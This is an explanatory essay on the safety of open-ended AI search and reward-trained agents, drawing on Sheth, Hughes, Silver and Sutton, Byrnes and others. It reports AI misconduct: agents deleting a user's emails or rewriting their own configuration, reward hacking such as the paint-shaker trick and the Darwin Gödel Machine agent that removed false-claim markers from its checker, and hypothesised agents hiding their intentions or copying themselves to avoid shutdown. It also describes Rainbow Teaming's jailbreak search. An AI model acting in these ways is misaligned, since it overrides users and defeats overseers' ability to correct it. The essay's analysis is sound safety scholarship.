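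The evidence from nature on steering such processes is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in about 30 generations, but an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia caused great damage without solving the problem they were meant to fix. One difference is that the fox breeders chose which animals bred in every generation, and nobody did this with the toads.

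Ecoffet and colleagues suggest running a search for a while, copying it, and continuing the copies with different random numbers to see how far they diverge. Separate runs of the Picbreeder agents sometimes converged on soda cans, which gives a rough idea of what this test might show. A search that relies on one language model's choices may therefore be easier to predict than Ecoffet and colleagues feared, but only because it is less creative.

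Another proposed test is to find as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. This is hard because a search usually identifies bad behaviours by trying them. Crashes in a simulator do no harm, but researchers can't release a virus to find out whether it is dangerous. Ecoffet and colleagues say they have few confident recommendations, and most of their paper is a list of experiments for other researchers to run.

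### Safety tests that go out of date

In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) describe the problem using the same observer that defines open-endedness. At time t, the observer estimates the harm R that a future product will do, and the product counts as acceptably safe if R is at most a threshold ε. A safety check goes out of date when a product in the near future meets the threshold but a later one doesn't.

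Suppose a system designs a new industrial chemical every day and the harm threshold is 1. After 100 days, chemists estimate a harm of 0.2 for the next design and 1.5 for the design a year later, which may belong to a family they know little about. If they approve the whole system because the next design looks safe, they also approve the later design, whose estimated harm is above the threshold.

The definition of novelty guarantees that later products are harder to predict, but not that they are more harmful. POET's obstacle courses became much harder to predict, but the worst possible outcome was a simulated robot falling over. Sheth and colleagues accept that their parallel argument about human values needs an extra assumption about what those values are. So they show that repeated checks are needed because early results can't rule out later harm, but they don't show that harm is likely.

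They also cite incidents involving OpenClaw, a popular program that lets a language model act on a user's behalf. In one, an agent started deleting a user's emails after it compressed its memory and lost an instruction to ask first. The user couldn't stop it remotely. In another, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. These are reports of single incidents, and neither agent was searching for novelty. But the second shows that an agent's behaviour can drift without any change to the model's weights if the agent can edit its own instructions.

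One proposed remedy is to layer monitors, so that those using little compute check everything and pass suspicious cases to better ones. Another is to limit how much more complex each product may be than the last. A third is to keep exploration close to behaviours already known to be safe, but this would make the search less useful for deceptive problems, where the necessary stepping stone may be far from anything familiar.

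Sheth and colleagues go too far when they claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety must worsen the third. Closing a hole in the isolated environment where a system runs makes it safer without slowing it down or narrowing its search. The trade-off applies only after developers have made improvements like this.

### When people can no longer follow

In the 2024 position paper, Hughes and colleagues argue that people must be able to understand what an open-ended system makes, guide what it makes next, and adapt their institutions to the results. Guiding the system is difficult even when people understand the results, because there may be no written goal to change. Hughes and colleagues also want the system to point out unexpected and possibly important results, since its users won't know to ask about them.

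They consider these requirements part of building a useful system as well as a safe one. By their definition, a system stops being open-ended for people once people can no longer learn from it, so anyone who wants to build a system that is open-ended for people has a reason to make it explain itself.

But a system that no longer counts as open-ended can stay in use, because people can use results they don't understand when a test can confirm them. Suppose a program designs medicines, and after a thousand designs no chemist can explain why any of them work. The program fails the learnability condition, but it can keep designing medicines, and its owner has little reason to switch it off if patients recover. The Riemann proof is a milder example, because programs could check it before people fully understood it.

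A system can also be open-ended and dangerous. A program that designed ever stronger poisons could qualify, because its designs could be both novel and learnable for toxicologists. Hughes and colleagues recognise that discoveries can have harmful uses and don't claim that open-endedness makes a system safe. So "open-ended for people" is a useful design aim, but a regulator would need a separate test for harm.

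Some failures may appear only when several systems interact. Hughes and colleagues recommend handling these with safety measures that improve with each failure, much as society responds to new technologies. This approach works for failures that people notice and survive.

### Getting the reward without the result

Silver and Sutton expect learning from experience to bring some safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning could notice that it is upsetting people and change its behaviour. Developers could also correct a bad reward by trial and error. If an agent were making too many paperclips, for instance, signs of human concern could change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people adjust the goals they set each other, and admit that neither process guarantees a perfect match with what people want. Physical experiments also take time, which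 may slow AI self-improvement.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, agrees that powerful AI will probably consist of reinforcement learning agents, but he thinks the plan for controlling them will fail, as he explains in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025).

His argument starts with two ways that training can go wrong. The first is a reward that reinforces the wrong behaviour. In a boat-racing game, an agent collected points by spinning in circles while on fire instead of finishing the course. The second is an error in the value function, the estimate of future reward that the agent uses to compare plans. The estimate is reliable in situations like those the agent has already met, but an inventive plan may lead to an unfamiliar situation where the estimate is wrong. The reward will correct the estimate afterwards, but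 that is too late if the plan was for the agent to copy itself to another computer.

Byrnes gives a human example of the second problem. Many people refuse to try an addictive drug, although it would activate their brain's reward system. Some people with an addiction take medicine that blocks the drug's effect, which amounts to editing their own reward. We think this is wise, but if an agent did the same, its programmer would no longer know what it was pursuing.

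Next, he explains why today's successes are weak evidence that the problem is under control. Developers train an agent, see what it does, switch it off if they don't like the result, change the reward and try again. This works until an agent can plan well enough to expect to be switched off. Just as a person who thinks the cafeteria may be closed packs a lunch, such an agent could prepare by hiding its intentions or copying itself. The method might therefore produce better and better products for years before it failed.

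He then argues that such an agent would have no reason to care about people. A person who sees Ahmed queuing for ice cream may want to join in because of her social instincts, while an agent without those instincts learns only that queuing leads to ice cream. Language models behave considerately because pretraining makes them produce what people would have written. An agent that learns mainly from rewards for heart rate, sleep and steps has neither social instincts nor this tendency to imitate people, so Byrnes expects it to cooperate only when doing so benefits it.

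The fitness assistant described earlier earned one point for every thousand extra steps and scored 3 for the evening walks. Byrnes suggests that an agent could cheat this reward by strapping the tracker to a paint shaker. If that added 100,000 steps a day, it would score 100. Even after the user's complaint halved the weight on steps, the shaker would score 50, while the lunchtime walks would score 2. Changing the weights doesn't help, but if the user noticed the shaker, the developers could stop counting its steps. Silver and Sutton's plan works as long as people notice the trick and the agent can't prevent the correction. Byrnes's worst case is an agent that forces the user to exercise and stops anyone from switching it off.

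An agent rewarded mainly for the person's satisfaction could still obtain approval by threatening or deceiving them. Silver and Sutton hope that an agent will notice distress, but it could do so without trying to relieve it, as a con artist does. Their comparison with people who set each other goals also relies on both sides having human social instincts.

Real experiments are more likely to slow AI discovery in medicine than in software. A drug trial takes months, but the systems that rewrite GPU kernels can test a new version quickly, and Dream-RSI can evaluate a search policy on old records. Training an agent in a simulated world, as Ineffable's investors suggest the company will do, removes most of this delay. Slow experiments also don't prevent a single action from causing harm.

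One reader of the post replied that reward gaming also makes AI less useful, so companies may have to solve it before they can build very capable agents. AlphaZero could become so strong because Go offers almost no way to cheat. Byrnes answered that people could withhold the reward until they were sure the work was good. He thinks that would be enough to sell the agent, but not to make it safe once it could take control of the reward.

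Nobody has built the kind of agent Byrnes describes, and he has no experiment to support his claim that kindness in such an agent would almost certainly be an act. He bases the claim on how the algorithms work. He is careful about evidence that might seem to support him. When users reported that OpenAI's o3 model lied and cheated, he objected in *Steve Byrnes's Shortform* to calling this reward hacking, because the model receives no reward while people are using it. It may have learned to cheat for reward during training, but he pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether it had.

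*Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that reward failures will return in the next generation of AI because developers write rewards in code, not in ordinary language. This applies less clearly to Silver and Sutton's proposal, whose reward comes from a neural network that takes in the user's conversations. Such a network could interpret "get fitter" better than a formula does, but a strong search could find its blind spots, as the Picbreeder agents did when they produced psychedelic patterns. As of early 2026, Byrnes was still looking for a reward that would produce an agent people could live with, he told Shapira in *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*.

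### An agent that gamed its own score

The Darwin Gödel Machine, whose coding agents edit their own code, is a small real example. Its developers tried to use it to fix a fault in which agents claimed to have run tools when they hadn't. One agent got a top score by removing the markers that the checking program used to detect false claims. The checker then detected no false claims, although the fault was still there.

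This shows that a score based on what an agent did can still be gamed if the agent controls part of the measurement. The agent need not have intended to deceive anyone, since a search that tries many edits and keeps the high-scoring ones will tend to find such tricks. The result supports Byrnes's first step, but not his later claims about agents that hide their plans.

The developers ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, restricted them to coding tasks, and monitored the changes. The archive recorded where each version came from, so people could trace the trick back to the edit that introduced it. The agents couldn't change the rules for keeping versions and choosing parents. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) presents this as a limitation that future work might remove, but the restriction also keeps part of the system under human control.

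These precautions suited a coding experiment whose results people could inspect. They would offer less protection to a company whose agents needed internet access or produced more changes than anyone could read.

### Searching for a model's weaknesses

Open-endedness research has also given safety researchers a useful tool for red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults before someone else does. People who test a language model by hand tend to repeat attacks that worked before, and a search for the single most effective attack has the same problem.

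Rainbow Teaming, which Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses quality-diversity instead. Its archive is a grid, as in MAP-Elites, with kinds of harmful content along one side and styles of attack along the other. A language model rewrites a stored prompt to fit a chosen cell, and another model judges whether the new prompt is better at getting an unsafe answer from the target model than the one already there. The filled grid shows where the target is weak, and developers can train the target on the stored prompts to make it more resistant.

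Sheth and colleagues accept this as a benefit of open-ended methods, but answer that the faults of open-ended systems themselves still need study. The grid, like any behaviour descriptor, also limits the search to the kinds of harm that someone included in it. The judge may miss unsafe answers or flag harmless ones. The target also stays the same during the search, so testing a system that keeps changing would mean repeating the search and adding new kinds of harm as the system learned to do new things.

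### The two routes compared

The table compares open-ended search built on a foundation model with an agent that learns mainly from rewards.

| Question | Open-ended search with a foundation model | Experience-first agent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | People set the conditions, and a model often chooses what to pursue | People choose a reward, which user feedback may adjust | Experiments for the first, a proposal for the second |
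| Can people read the reasoning? | Often, because the model writes text and code | Less often, if it develops its own way of thinking | Mostly argument |
| Does human data leave human values in place? | Probably some | Some after pretraining, probably none from a clean start | Argument only |
| Can people stop it or roll it back? | They can restore old versions if the model is frozen | They can restore old weights but lose what it learned since | Practice for simple systems, argument for powerful ones |

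With an explicit reward, people can at least predict what the agent will favour. But an agent built on Sutton's OaK design would also set itself subproblems, and Byrnes expects future agents to learn in open-ended ways by themselves, which he thinks will make them harder to control. An experience-first agent that keeps inventing skills could have both a reward that fails to capture what people intended and behaviour that nobody can anticipate.

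Readable reasoning is helpful only if it is accurate and short enough to read. The coding agents that claimed to have run tools left readable text that was false, and the original Riemann proof was too long for a person to check. Still, an investigator can compare a false statement in English with the record of what happened. Investigators may lose this advantage if Silver and Sutton's agents stop thinking in human language.

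Byrnes thinks people can, with caveats, take a language model's apparent niceness at face value because it comes from human writing. He also says models show small but increasing amounts of ruthless behaviour as their abilities depend more on reinforcement learning. If that is right, an agent that starts with pretraining and then learns from experience for years could gradually lose its human habits, though nobody knows how quickly. Researchers could measure this by saving copies of the agent during training and giving each copy the same chances to cheat, including some when nobody appears to be checking.

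A clean-slate agent would have no such habits to lose. Some researchers think that agents learning together may learn to cooperate on their own, although Sheth and colleagues doubt that cooperation seen in controlled settings would last. Even if it did, agents that had learned to cooperate with each other in a simulated world would not necessarily care about people, because they would never have encountered any.

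Restoring an earlier version is simplest when a frozen model keeps its discoveries in an archive, since people can delete one bad skill and leave the rest. An agent that stores everything in its weights is harder to repair, because going back to last month's copy also removes the useful things it has learned since. Neither deleting a skill nor restoring an old copy undoes actions the system has already taken. The OpenClaw agent that deleted emails wasn't a powerful system, but its user still needed a way to stop it before it finished.
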